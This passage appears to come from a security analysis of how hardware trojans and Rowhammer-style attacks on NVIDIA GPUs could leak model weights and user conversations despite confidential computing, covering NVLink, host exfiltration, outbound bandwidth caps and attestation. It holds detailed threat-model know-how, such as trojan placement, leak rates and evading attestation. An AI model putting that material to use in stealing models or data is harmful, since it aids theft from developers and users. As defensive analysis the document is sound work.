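How long the cached translation lasted depended on how much other traffic competed for cache space. It was still there after a day on a nearly idle machine, but the attack was reliable for only about an hour with web radio playing and a minute with low-resolution video. Using the translation regularly kept it cached through ten hours of web radio, but the attack still failed with higher-resolution video.

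A hostile host would not need this trick because it controls the IOMMU table. The finding matters more to an investigator, who might inspect the table and wrongly conclude that the GPU could not have reached a page.

### GPUBreach and GPUThor

GPUBreach began with an ordinary program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. Lin and colleagues changed bits in the GPU's page tables using Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory cells so quickly that bits in neighboring rows flip. The changed bits gave their program access to all of the GPU's memory, so they could steal another program's cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model.

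Lin and colleagues then redirected entries in the GPU's page tables to CPU memory. The IOMMU was on, so the GPU could reach only the buffers that NVIDIA's driver had opened for it. The GPU's management hardware normally writes certain values to those buffers, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used these values without checking them. A false value made the driver write outside its buffer, which eventually gave them full control of the operating system.

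The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, since the GPU never wrote to a forbidden page. Lin and colleagues confirmed the driver flaws in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also reproduced the final stage on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but had to simulate the bit flips on both.

GPUBreach required the A6000's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit and detect two, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defense against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated ECC with a more intensive pattern of memory accesses. With ECC off, GPUThor caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack on a GPU.

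When three bits flipped in the same small block, ECC could miscorrect them, and the attacking program kept running. The GPU detected two flipped bits but took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needed | IOMMU |
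|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderclap | Custom device on a programmable chip | A physical connection to the computer | On |
| Zhu and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, Intel IOMMU | Brief ability to load kernel code | Off, or on with a stale cached translation |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, ECC off | Ability to run a GPU program | On |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000, ECC on | Ability to run a GPU program | On with three flipped bits; off with two |

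### What this means for a GPU in confidential mode

None of these experiments shows an attack on a GPU in confidential mode. GPUBreach lists that case as "Unknown". GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards that Lin and colleagues tested, and the H100 uses HBM. But Lin and colleagues cite an NVIDIA notice suggesting that Rowhammer may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, so the question remains open.

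In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the CVM, so a driver flaw like the one GPUBreach exploited could let a malicious GPU take over the CVM. A trojan could then reach the CVM's private memory without TDISP, even though the IOMMU still blocked direct access. The trojan wouldn't need Rowhammer, because it would already be in the GPU. If the host was hostile to begin with, the trojan also wouldn't need control of the host's operating system to leak tensors.

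Encryption would make this harder for an outsider forging messages from the GSP, the GPU's management processor. It would help little against a trojan in the GSP, which has the keys and could send false values in valid messages. Nobody has demonstrated this against a CVM, and NVIDIA may have fixed some of the flaws in newer drivers.

Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted and check each value before using it. That would help protect the CVM's private memory, but not the weights and prompts already in the GPU.

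## NVLink and direct CPU–GPU links

A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link. Newer GPUs encrypt this traffic, but the GPU that receives the data decrypts it. One GPU with a trojan could therefore expose data from uncompromised GPUs as well as its own share of the model.

### Why GPUs need a faster link

NVLink carries data directly between GPUs, and chips called NVSwitches connect each GPU in a group to all the others. Each Blackwell GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and each Rubin GPU has 3.6, according to VentureBeat.

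The two common ways to divide a model among GPUs are pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, and tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every layer.

In a pipeline of eight GPUs, each GPU runs ten of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers and passes its activations to the next, so each token requires seven transfers. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs usually have to combine their results twice in every layer, or 160 times per token. Each time, they combine 8,192 numbers of two bytes:

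160 × 8,192 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes per token

The delay matters more than the amount of data. Yin and Wang measured an overhead of about 330 microseconds per copy. If all 160 exchanges per token went through the CPU, this overhead would add at least 53 milliseconds per token, limiting a conversation to about 19 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time.

### Encryption by generation

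Hopper's first confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one CVM all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in a server. The 2023 talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft staff described encrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from the released version to improve performance. Data on the PCIe link to the CPU is still encrypted.

A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could intercept the NVLink traffic. It adds that analyzers for a proprietary link are hard to obtain, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that tapping the link might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles would stop most thieves, but probably not a government with access to the building.

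Because the links are unencrypted, the customer also has to trust the NVSwitches, which handle activations in plaintext. NVSwitches are also PCIe devices, and NVIDIA's release notes describe a firmware fault that could make a GPU or an NVSwitch drop off the PCIe bus. A trojan in a Hopper NVSwitch could therefore see traffic between the GPUs and might have its own route to host memory, even if none of the GPUs contained a trojan.

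Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. However, in August 2025, NVIDIA's drivers still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. A customer later reported in the same thread that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under driver 590.

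NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists encrypted NVLink for up to eight B200s or B300s. In the tests it reports of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, confidential mode reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging just under 4%, so NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance describes the better results. The model's weights take up about 397 GB at one byte each, and Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 GB of memory per B300, so the test must have used at least two GPUs, and presumably NVLink.

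The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain that covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced in October that the platform was available to customers (Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). But the accounts of its encryption come from NVIDIA or repeat its announcements, and they describe the design without reporting any tests of it.

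### What link encryption stops

Encrypting NVLink protects data from a wiretap between the chips, and from an untrusted switch if the switch doesn't have the keys. A switch that only forwards packets doesn't need the keys, but one that adds up the GPUs' results in transit would have to read those results. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink pathway, but they don't specify whether the NVSwitches can decrypt it.

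*CloakLM* raises the further threat of another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network. NVIDIA's current rules for confidential containers, which run applications inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs), prevent this on eight-GPU servers. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, a CVM that uses several GPUs must have all the GPUs on the host.

None of this helps if one of the customer's own GPUs has a trojan. The other GPUs encrypt activations and send them to that GPU because it needs them for its part of the calculation. The trojan can read the activations as soon as the GPU decrypts them.

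### What one GPU in eight can see

Much of each layer in a language model consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function f between them. If X is the layer's input, and A and B are its weight matrices, the output is:

Z = f(XA)B

Tensor parallelism cuts A into eight blocks of columns and B into eight blocks of rows. GPU number i holds Aᵢ and Bᵢ and calculates its part of the output:

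Zᵢ = f(XAᵢ)Bᵢ

The GPUs then add the eight parts to get Z. This works because f acts on each number separately. The layer's attention part, which relates tokens to one another, divides its heads among the GPUs in a similar way.

A trojaned GPU would therefore hold one-eighth of the weights. But it would see all of X and Z in every layer, and would usually receive the user's prompt as token numbers too, so it could spy on users about as well as if all eight GPUs in the group were trojaned.

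A GPU in a pipeline also holds one-eighth of the weights, but it sees activations only from its own layers and the layer just before them. How easily an attacker could read conversations depends on the GPU's position. The first GPU receives the prompt as token numbers, then each new output token, which the model needs to generate the next one. The last GPU produces the output, and the GPUs in between receive only activations.

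The table gives the shares for Llama 3 70B, whose weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each.

| What one trojaned GPU in eight has | Tensor parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 17.5 GB: an eighth of nearly every matrix | About 17.5 GB: ten complete layers |
| KV cache, per token | 40,960 bytes: one head in every layer | 40,960 bytes: every head in ten layers |
| Activations passed between layers | All | Those entering, within and leaving its ten layers |
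| Prompts and outputs as token numbers | Usually prompts and outputs | Both at the first GPU, outputs at the last, neither in between |

Neither share of the weights is a working model. Ten complete layers might still be useful to someone studying the design, but an eighth of every matrix would be harder to use alone.

But a trojan in a tensor-parallel group could also record what the missing weights do. For a known input, it could subtract its own part, Zᵢ, from Z to get the combined output of the other seven GPUs. With enough examples, an attacker could try to train replacements for the missing weights, one layer at a time. That should be easier than imitating a model from its answers alone, but it would be a large project and the copy might be poor.

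These shares hold if the trojaned GPU can read only what its peers send it. But NVLink also lets GPUs read one another's memory directly, and *CloakLM* lists this as a way for a hostile GPU to steal weights. If the other GPUs open only small areas of memory to their peers for exchanging activations, the trojan would be limited to roughly the shares above, but if they open all of their protected memory, one trojan could read the entire model.

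### Combining shares from many servers

A popular model runs on many servers, each with an identical copy, so an attacker could combine shares from different ones. Suppose that 1% of GPUs have the trojan, spread at random, and that every server divides the model in the same way. The chance that all eight GPUs in a particular server have it is 0.01⁸, or one in ten quadrillion. Across N servers, though, the chance of finding at least one trojaned GPU in each of the eight positions is:

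(1 − 0.99ᴺ)⁸

For 500 servers this is about 95%. An attacker with access to all of them could probably assemble the complete model from around 40 trojaned chips out of 4,000.

The attacker would need far less luck to read some users' conversations. At the same 1% rate, an eight-GPU server has about an 8% chance of containing at least one trojaned GPU, and a 72-GPU rack has about a 52% chance. In larger security domains, the safety of more data depends on every chip being free of trojans.

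### How the data reaches the host

NVLink between GPUs doesn't connect to the host's memory, so a trojan that has gathered data from other GPUs still has to send it to the host over PCIe or a direct link to the CPU.

The trojan couldn't export the plaintext through an uncompromised GPU, because that GPU's copy engine would encrypt it for the CVM. At least one compromised device needs its own path to the host. This is a minor obstacle in an eight-GPU server, since every GPU has a PCIe link.

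PCIe would be the bottleneck for a trojan that leaks data from other GPUs. Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth is about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly 16 times the PCIe speed that Yin and Wang measured on a B300. The trojan could therefore receive data much faster than it could write it to host memory, and would have to select what to leak.

Ordinary servers often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing. This incompatibility removes one legitimate reason for a GPU to send data straight to a network card.

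### Direct links to the CPU

In some systems NVIDIA connects the CPU and GPU with NVLink-C2C, a coherent link, which means each chip can use the other's memory and see its latest contents without software copying the data first.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 36 Grace CPUs and 72 Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA, a 900 GB/s NVLink-C2C connection joins each Grace CPU to two GPUs. Each CPU has up to 480 GB of memory, and the rack's CPUs have 17 TB in total (NVIDIA). In ordinary operation, the GPUs can address this memory directly.

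Grace cannot run CVMs, however, because it lacks Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the counterpart of Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm had finalized CCA and didn't want to delay the product.

Other sources are less clear. When a user asked in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* whether the GB200 also lacked confidential computing, the reply said the limitation was specific to the GB10, a smaller chip. Supermicro, a server vendor, advertises the similar GB300 NVL72 alongside confidential computing. Both sources may be referring to the GPUs' own features. The answer about CCA is more convincing because it gives a reason, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* also reports that Vera has CCA and Grace doesn't. NVIDIA's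 release notes for confidential containers list only AMD and Intel CPUs. A customer should therefore assume that a Grace system cannot protect a virtual machine from its host.

Vera adds CCA and encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. NVIDIA's white paper, reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, calls Vera the first confidential CPU to support TDISP for coherent devices such as GPUs. TDISP is the standard for admitting a device to a CVM. Vera also encrypts the NVLink-C2C connection. The GPU can then work directly in the CVM's memory without bounce buffers.

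Each Vera CPU has up to 1.5 TB of memory and a link to its GPUs that carries 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions (NVIDIA). NVIDIA suggests using this memory for parts of the KV cache that don't fit on the GPU.

| System | CPU support for CVMs | Link between GPUs in multi-GPU confidential mode | Link between CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight GPUs | AMD or Intel | Unencrypted | PCIe, with encrypted bounce buffers |
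| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | AMD or Intel | Encrypted | PCIe, with encrypted bounce buffers; TDISP on compatible systems |
| Grace Blackwell, 72 GPUs | None | No CVM mode | NVLink-C2C |
| Vera Rubin, 72 GPUs | Arm CCA | Encrypted | Encrypted NVLink-C2C, with direct access |

Vera's link carries up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a trojan could leak data much faster over it than over PCIe. As with PCIe, encrypting the link wouldn't prevent a leak.

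The GPU would still need access to memory that the host can read. In its description, NVIDIA says that an admitted GPU can reach the CVM's memory, but not whether it can also write to the CVM's shared pages or to memory outside the CVM. If the CPU confined the GPU to the CVM's private pages, the host couldn't read the leaked plaintext. Whether the CPU does this is probably the most important open question about Vera Rubin for this attack.

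On AMD and Intel systems, the CPU that limits the GPU's access comes from a second manufacturer. Vera Rubin also lacks this protection. NVIDIA designs both its CPU and its GPU, so a corrupt insider or a compromised design tool might be able to affect both.

NVIDIA now also offers a bare-metal mode, in which an AI developer runs the whole server and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. The developer controls the operating system, so a thief who wanted plaintext that a trojan had written to ordinary memory would have to compromise that system or find another way to read the server's memory.

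## How host software would collect and export the data

Once a trojan writes plaintext to memory that the host can read, ordinary software can copy the data and send it over the server's network connection. The attacker has to compromise the host as well as the chip. Getting a large model out of the building is likely to be the slowest step.

### Dividing the work between chip and host

The Wi-Fi trojan that Barbaza and colleagues built hid weights in radio signals because it had no other way to export them. A GPU trojan would not need a transmitter because it could write tensors to host memory, where software could collect and export them. Software is also much easier to change than a chip, so the attacker could decide which models to steal and where to send them long after the GPU left the factory.

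Confidential computing assumes that the host is hostile, so the host's half of the attack falls within the official threat model. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) and *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog), a later paper on speeding up confidential mode, also treat the host as open to attack but trust the GPU. Under these assumptions, nothing stops the host from copying the shared pages.

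Yang and colleagues mention briefly that an attacker is unlikely to intercept data by inserting a trojan into a GPU's memory stacks, because the parts are so small. That is a good argument that someone is unlikely to tamper with a finished chip, but a manufacturer already works at that scale.

The main drawback of splitting the work is that the attacker needs the trojan and the host software on the same server. If 1% of GPUs contained the trojan, about 8% of eight-GPU servers would have at least one, so an intruder who had taken over 25 servers at random would expect to find a trojan in only two. If every GPU of that type had the trojan, all 25 would be useful. An operator stealing from its own customers would not have this problem, because it already controls every host.

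The trojan must also write the data where the host software can find it. If the trojan's designer fixes the location in advance, a different memory layout could make the scheme fail, and nobody can update the circuit. If the host sends the location to the chip, the trojan needs more circuitry to receive it, which gives investigators something else to find.

### The NHN Cloud intrusion

A break-in at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, shows that attackers can take over hosts in an AI data center. *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the company published a notice on December 6 saying attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers and installed malware in its Gwangju region. They had breached a hypervisor and containers, which are isolated applications that share an operating system. NHN Cloud found traces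 of outside communication involving some of the customers' virtual machines on that hypervisor.

The Gwangju data center is a key part of NHN Cloud's AI infrastructure, and the company buys most of its AI chips from NVIDIA, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a Chinese news brief based on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV.

These reports contain no evidence of a hardware trojan, and they do not say whether the affected customers used confidential computing. NHN Cloud has not disclosed which driver flaws the attackers used. It is also unclear what they took. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the company says no data was stolen. ThreatRoundup reports a weaker statement, that NHN Cloud has not confirmed a leak of personal data. That would not rule out the theft of model weights, which are not personal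 data.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the CVM, so a flaw in it would not give intruders direct access to the hypervisor. But they have other ways in, such as management tools. NHN Cloud also had to disable the programming interface of a compromised management tool, and confidential data centers use such tools too.

An intruder who gained access to the hypervisor of a server with a trojaned GPU could collect the plaintext, but only if they knew where the trojan wrote it. They would need to be working with whoever planted the trojan, or to have found it independently.

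### Turning memory into a model

The collector must first recognize tensors among everything else in host memory. Ciphertext looks random, whereas the weights in a layer usually cluster around zero, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. A defender could use the same difference to detect a leak.

The thief then has to work out which layer and matrix each piece belongs to, and how the model stores its numbers. Many models follow published architectures, which narrows the possibilities. But the software that runs a model may rearrange its tensors for speed.

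A model that runs on eight GPUs is split among them. With pipeline parallelism, the thief would have to put blocks of complete layers in the right order. With tensor parallelism, nearly every matrix would be in eight slices that the thief would have to join correctly. The thief could easily check the result, because a badly assembled model produces nonsense. The thief could also export the pieces first and assemble them elsewhere.

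No published trojan experiment has gone through all of these steps with a large model.

Stealing conversations requires much less reconstruction than stealing weights, but the collector has to keep running as long as the spying continues. A thief who wants only the weights can delete the collector after getting a complete copy.

### Stealing a 400 GB model

A model with 400 billion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), takes up 400 GB, or 50 GB on each of eight GPUs if it is split equally. An H100's protected memory can hold that share, with some room left over for the KV cache.

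A full-width PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. If the trojan used 1% of this, or 0.64 GB per second, each GPU could write out its share in:

50 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 78 seconds

All eight GPUs could do this at once, because each has its own link. The whole model would reach host memory in less than 90 seconds.

The server's outside connection is usually slower, and engineers measure it in bits rather than bytes. The model contains 3.2 trillion bits, which gives these export times if nothing else uses the connection:

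| Speed of the outside connection | Time to export the model |
|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 5 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 53 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 9 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 3.7 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 37 days |

Even at 1% of their capacity, the eight PCIe links together carry about 41 Gb/s, four times as much as the fastest connection in the table, so the outbound network connection is the bottleneck.

If the trojan writes data faster than the software can export it, the software has to store the backlog. A 400 GB model would fill 40% of the 1 TB of main memory in the test server Yang and colleagues used. Moving the data to disk would free the memory but leave a second copy that investigators could find. Alternatively, the trojan could write more slowly. To match an export rate of 1 Mb/s, each of the eight GPUs would write only about 16 kilobytes per second, a tiny fraction of its link's capacity.

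A thief might not need a fast connection. The first attempt to break into NHN Cloud came on November 29, seven days before the company published its notice. NHN Cloud is still working out when the breach took place, so the attackers may have had much less than a week. But a thief with a full week could export this model at 5.3 Mb/s, which is slower than many home internet connections.

### Spare capacity on the PCIe link

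A trojan that used 1% of the link would have little effect on the customer's own transfers, because confidential mode leaves most of the link idle. Yang and colleagues measured transfer speeds between the CPU and a GPU on a server with two Intel processors and H100 NVL cards, each card with a full-width PCIe 5.0 connection. They copied blocks of 64 bytes to 1 GB, and the fastest transfer in confidential mode reached 3.03 GB per second, less than 5% of the link's nominal capacity.

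Encryption on the CPU was the bottleneck. A single processor core could encrypt 3.36 GB per second with AES-GCM, only slightly more than the transfer rate. The remaining gap may come from copying the ciphertext into the bounce buffer and switching between the CVM and the software that manages it. Across a set of ordinary GPU programs, copying took 5.8 times as long in confidential mode on average, and almost 20 times as long in the worst case.

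Transfers can be slower still when a program needs more memory than the GPU has. NVIDIA's software can then keep some of the data in the CPU's memory and move pages to the GPU as needed. Yang and Jog found that the CPU encrypted these pages at only 1.3 GB per second, because the Linux encryption functions the driver uses do not spread the work over several cores.

A trojan would avoid this bottleneck because it would write plaintext, which the CPU doesn't have to encrypt or decrypt. The bottleneck also slows the customer's transfers, which would leave bandwidth on the link free for the trojan's writes.

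Yin and Wang's measurements on a B300 show that newer systems leave less capacity unused. Yang and Jog propose encrypting pages before the GPU requests them, which made programs 2.2 times as fast on average in simulation. But these improvements mainly help with loading data into the GPU. A leak would go the other way, where PCIe has separate capacity that is usually almost unused because a model's answers are small.

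### The traces a theft would leave

The collector would leave many of the same traces as other malware. It needs a program running on the host, memory or disk space for the data, and a connection to an outside address. NHN Cloud reported outside communication as one of the signs.

These signs would reveal a break-in, but not necessarily a trojan. Investigators who found malware on a host might reasonably conclude that the customers' data was safe because it was encrypted. The sign specific to this attack would be plaintext tensors in host memory, where confidential mode should never put them. Main memory loses its contents when the server is powered off, so a restart during the cleanup could destroy the best evidence.

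Large transfers inside a data center are hard to monitor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the networks that connect AI chips lack points where security tools can inspect traffic, and monitoring methods that work in ordinary companies may not be feasible at those networks' speeds. The report covers data centers that one company uses to train its own models, so its findings may apply less well to a public cloud. The findings also matter most for traffic between servers, but exported data has to cross the data center's outer boundary, where there is less traffic and ordinary monitoring works better.

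The Foundation for American Innovation also warns that existing standards don't define weight theft as a type of security incident. Staff may therefore have no prepared response to an unexplained large upload. Shutting down a cluster to investigate is expensive, so they may hesitate to do it on weak evidence.

An attacker who needed shares from many servers would have to install the collector on all of them, which would leave more traces. Controlling the management system could make installation easier. The think tank says a compromise of that system can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving it the strictest level of protection.

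### Limiting what can leave

If outbound network bandwidth is the bottleneck, a defender can reduce it. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues does this with physical limits.

The standard puts every system that can directly access the most sensitive weights inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the developer's network. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps how much data can leave per second. The larger network around the enclave has no outside connections, so stolen data would still need another way out after crossing the boundary.

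The cap's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the theft. A firewall that looks for suspicious traffic can miss the stolen data, and software on a compromised host can misreport what it is sending. A hardware limit outside the host restricts the volume of outgoing data whatever it contains, so it is one of the few defenses that would work against a trojan nobody suspected.

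To make a theft take at least T seconds, the defender has to keep the outgoing rate R below the model's size in bits, S, divided by that time:

R ≤ S ÷ T

A cap of 0.1 Mb/s would make exporting the 400 GB model take about a year, even if the thief had the whole connection. Legitimate output also has to fit under the cap, so a thief who didn't want to disrupt it could use only the spare capacity. If 10% were spare, the export would take about ten years. But the thief could shrink the model first. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 would halve the time, with some loss of quality, so the defender needs to allow a margin.

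Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. At about four bytes of text per token, a 0.1 Mb/s cap allows some 3,100 tokens per second for all users combined, which might be enough for a research team. A public service that sent 50 tokens per second to each of 100,000 people would need 160 Mb/s, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could export the model in less than six hours. Giving each server its own small cap would not solve this, because the thief could send a different part of the model through each one.

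The standard suggests several ways to reduce the output. Developers can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combine results before sending them, or remove the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They can also send out only high-level plans for experiments and have less capable models outside the enclave carry them out.

The cap makes it difficult for a developer to train models across several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Sites usually exchange gradients during distributed training, and these contain one number for every parameter. An uncompressed update is therefore about as large as the model, so sending it under the cap would take about as long as stealing the model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that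 such training may prove infeasible. They mention daily deliveries of gradients on physical media as a speculative alternative and have not yet decided what the bandwidth limits should be.

These measures protect a developer that controls its own building, but not a cloud customer whose provider is the thief, because the provider could remove the cap or take a disk out of the building.

### Small secrets under a cap

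A cap on outbound data that would delay the export of a model's weights by a year would barely delay the export of a password. The table shows how long different kinds of data would take to export. It uses the size of Llama 3 70B's KV cache and assumes that prompts and outputs are stored as token IDs.

| Stolen data | Size | At 1 Mb/s | At 0.1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
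| Conversation of 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| KV cache for that conversation | 330 megabytes | 44 minutes | 7 hours |
| The 400 GB model | 400 gigabytes | 37 days | 1 year |

Even at 0.1 Mb/s, a thief with the whole connection could export about 270,000 such conversations a day. No practical cap can prevent this, because the stolen conversations are the same size as the answers the system is meant to send. The standard therefore also calls for developers to track how much data leaves, look for unusual traffic patterns and check for data hidden inside legitimate messages. These measures might catch a careless thief, but unlike the cap, they depend on detecting the theft.

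A stolen encryption key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted data. The key for a GPU session would decrypt a recording of the traffic that carried the weights into the GPU, but that recording is as large as the weights. If it was made inside the enclave, the same cap would apply to exporting it.

The drives that carry models between enclaves are a greater risk. Someone who stole one would have the whole encrypted model and would need only its 32-byte key to read it. The SL5 draft calls for data to stay encrypted from its origin until it reaches the AI chip, so that only the chip can decrypt it. If the chip used the drive's key for this, a trojan could leak that key almost instantly under any cap. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key when the drive arrives would keep the drive's key out of the GPU, but the developer would then need to trust another system with the plaintext.

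## What attestation proves about the chip

Through attestation, a GPU gives a customer cryptographic evidence of its identity and firmware. This evidence can expose a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware, but it doesn't describe the chip's circuits, so a genuine GPU with a hardware trojan would pass.

### The procedure

The manufacturer burns a unique secret key, called the Device Identity Key, into each GPU's fuses, which are switches on the chip that can be set only once. NVIDIA signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

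The GPU signs its reports with a separate Attestation Key, which it derives from its fused secret s and its firmware F. Gu and colleagues do not give the exact function, but in outline it is:

Attestation Key = D(s, H(F))

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and D combines the fingerprint with the secret. Changing a single bit of F changes H(F), and therefore the Attestation Key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the Attestation Key, so anyone checking a report can trace the report to the chip.

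The program that checks the report is called the verifier, and it usually runs inside the CVM. It works as follows:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its two keys. The driver supplies three more, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier replaces with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It checks that each certificate has a valid signature from the one above it, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
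3. It sends the GPU a nonce, a number used only once, and gets back a signed report containing the same nonce. An attacker therefore can't reuse an old report.
4. It reads the report's 64 measurement records. Each contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected hashes for that version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. It checks the signatures on these lists, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), and compares the hashes with those in the report.
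6. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after this.

### What the GPU measures

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they changed NVIDIA's kernel driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. The customer has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation of the CVM.

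Attestation can detect some physical changes to the chip because the GPU measures its fuses. Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation after diagnostics programmed fuses to permanently turn off faulty memory channels. NVIDIA said that drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognize the repair as legitimate, and that the failures were not a security problem.

Attestation would not reveal a trojan unless the trojan changed one of the measured settings. The GPU can hash its firmware and fuse settings because it can read them as data, but it can't read its own transistors and wiring. A self-test would not solve this problem, because the suspect chip would be running the test.

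The latest version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has 31 detailed entries for each GPU, none of which concerns the circuits. Most concern certificates, signatures, software versions and whether the hashes match. Others give the GPU's model and identity, and show whether secure boot and debugging are on.

On BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network processor, one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The hardware configuration is a set of values that the chip can read, so two chips with different circuits could have the same configuration.

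### What attestation catches

| Problem | Does GPU attestation catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit GPU | Yes | It has no key with a certificate from NVIDIA |
| Genuine GPU sold as a different model | Yes, if the customer checks the model | The result includes the hardware model |
| Altered firmware | Yes | Secure boot rejects it, and its hash would not match |
| Outdated firmware | Yes, if NVIDIA has revoked it or the customer requires a newer version | The result includes version numbers and revocation status |
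| Altered kernel driver | No | The customer has to check it through CPU attestation |
| Genuine GPU in a different machine | No | The report does not show where the GPU is |
| Malicious firmware that NVIDIA has signed and listed | No, until NVIDIA revokes it | Its signature and hash are both valid |
| Changed circuits in a genuine GPU | No | The GPU does not measure its circuits |

A trojaned GPU could pass attestation without forging anything. If someone altered the design or the manufacturing masks, the factory would still give the finished chip a valid key, as it does every other chip. The chip could then run unmodified firmware and report the correct hashes while its extra circuits copied data to the host.

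A trojan in the circuits that produce the attestation report could let the GPU run altered firmware while reporting the hash of the approved version. The "yes" for altered firmware in the table therefore assumes that those circuits contain no such trojan.

NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". This is reasonable for firmware, but "unmodified" is too broad for the chip as a whole. "Independent" is also generous, because NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the expected hashes and the revocation service. Customers can run the verifier themselves or use NVIDIA's remote service, but both compare the evidence with NVIDIA's reference values, according to the company's *Architecture Overview*. Intel offers a separate verification service for machines that combine its CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA's service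 still checks the GPU.

Attestation would become more useful once someone had found a trojan by other means. NVIDIA's revocation service covers the identity certificates of individual GPUs, so the company could revoke the certificates of the affected chips, and customers' verifiers would then reject those chips. This would work well for a small batch. If every H100 had the trojan, NVIDIA would have to choose between revoking all of their certificates and leaving customers to use chips it knew were unsafe.

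### Malicious firmware with a valid signature

An attacker might be able to leak plaintext without changing the chip, by getting malicious code into NVIDIA's firmware before NVIDIA signs it. An insider could do this, and so could an intruder who altered the code before NVIDIA compiled it. If NVIDIA didn't notice, it would sign the firmware and publish its hash as an expected value, so every GPU running it would pass attestation.

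Stealing only the signing key would be less effective. The thief could sign firmware that the GPU would accept at startup, but a customer who checked the attestation report would notice that the firmware's hash was not on NVIDIA's list. To avoid detection, the thief would also have to get the hash onto a signed list.

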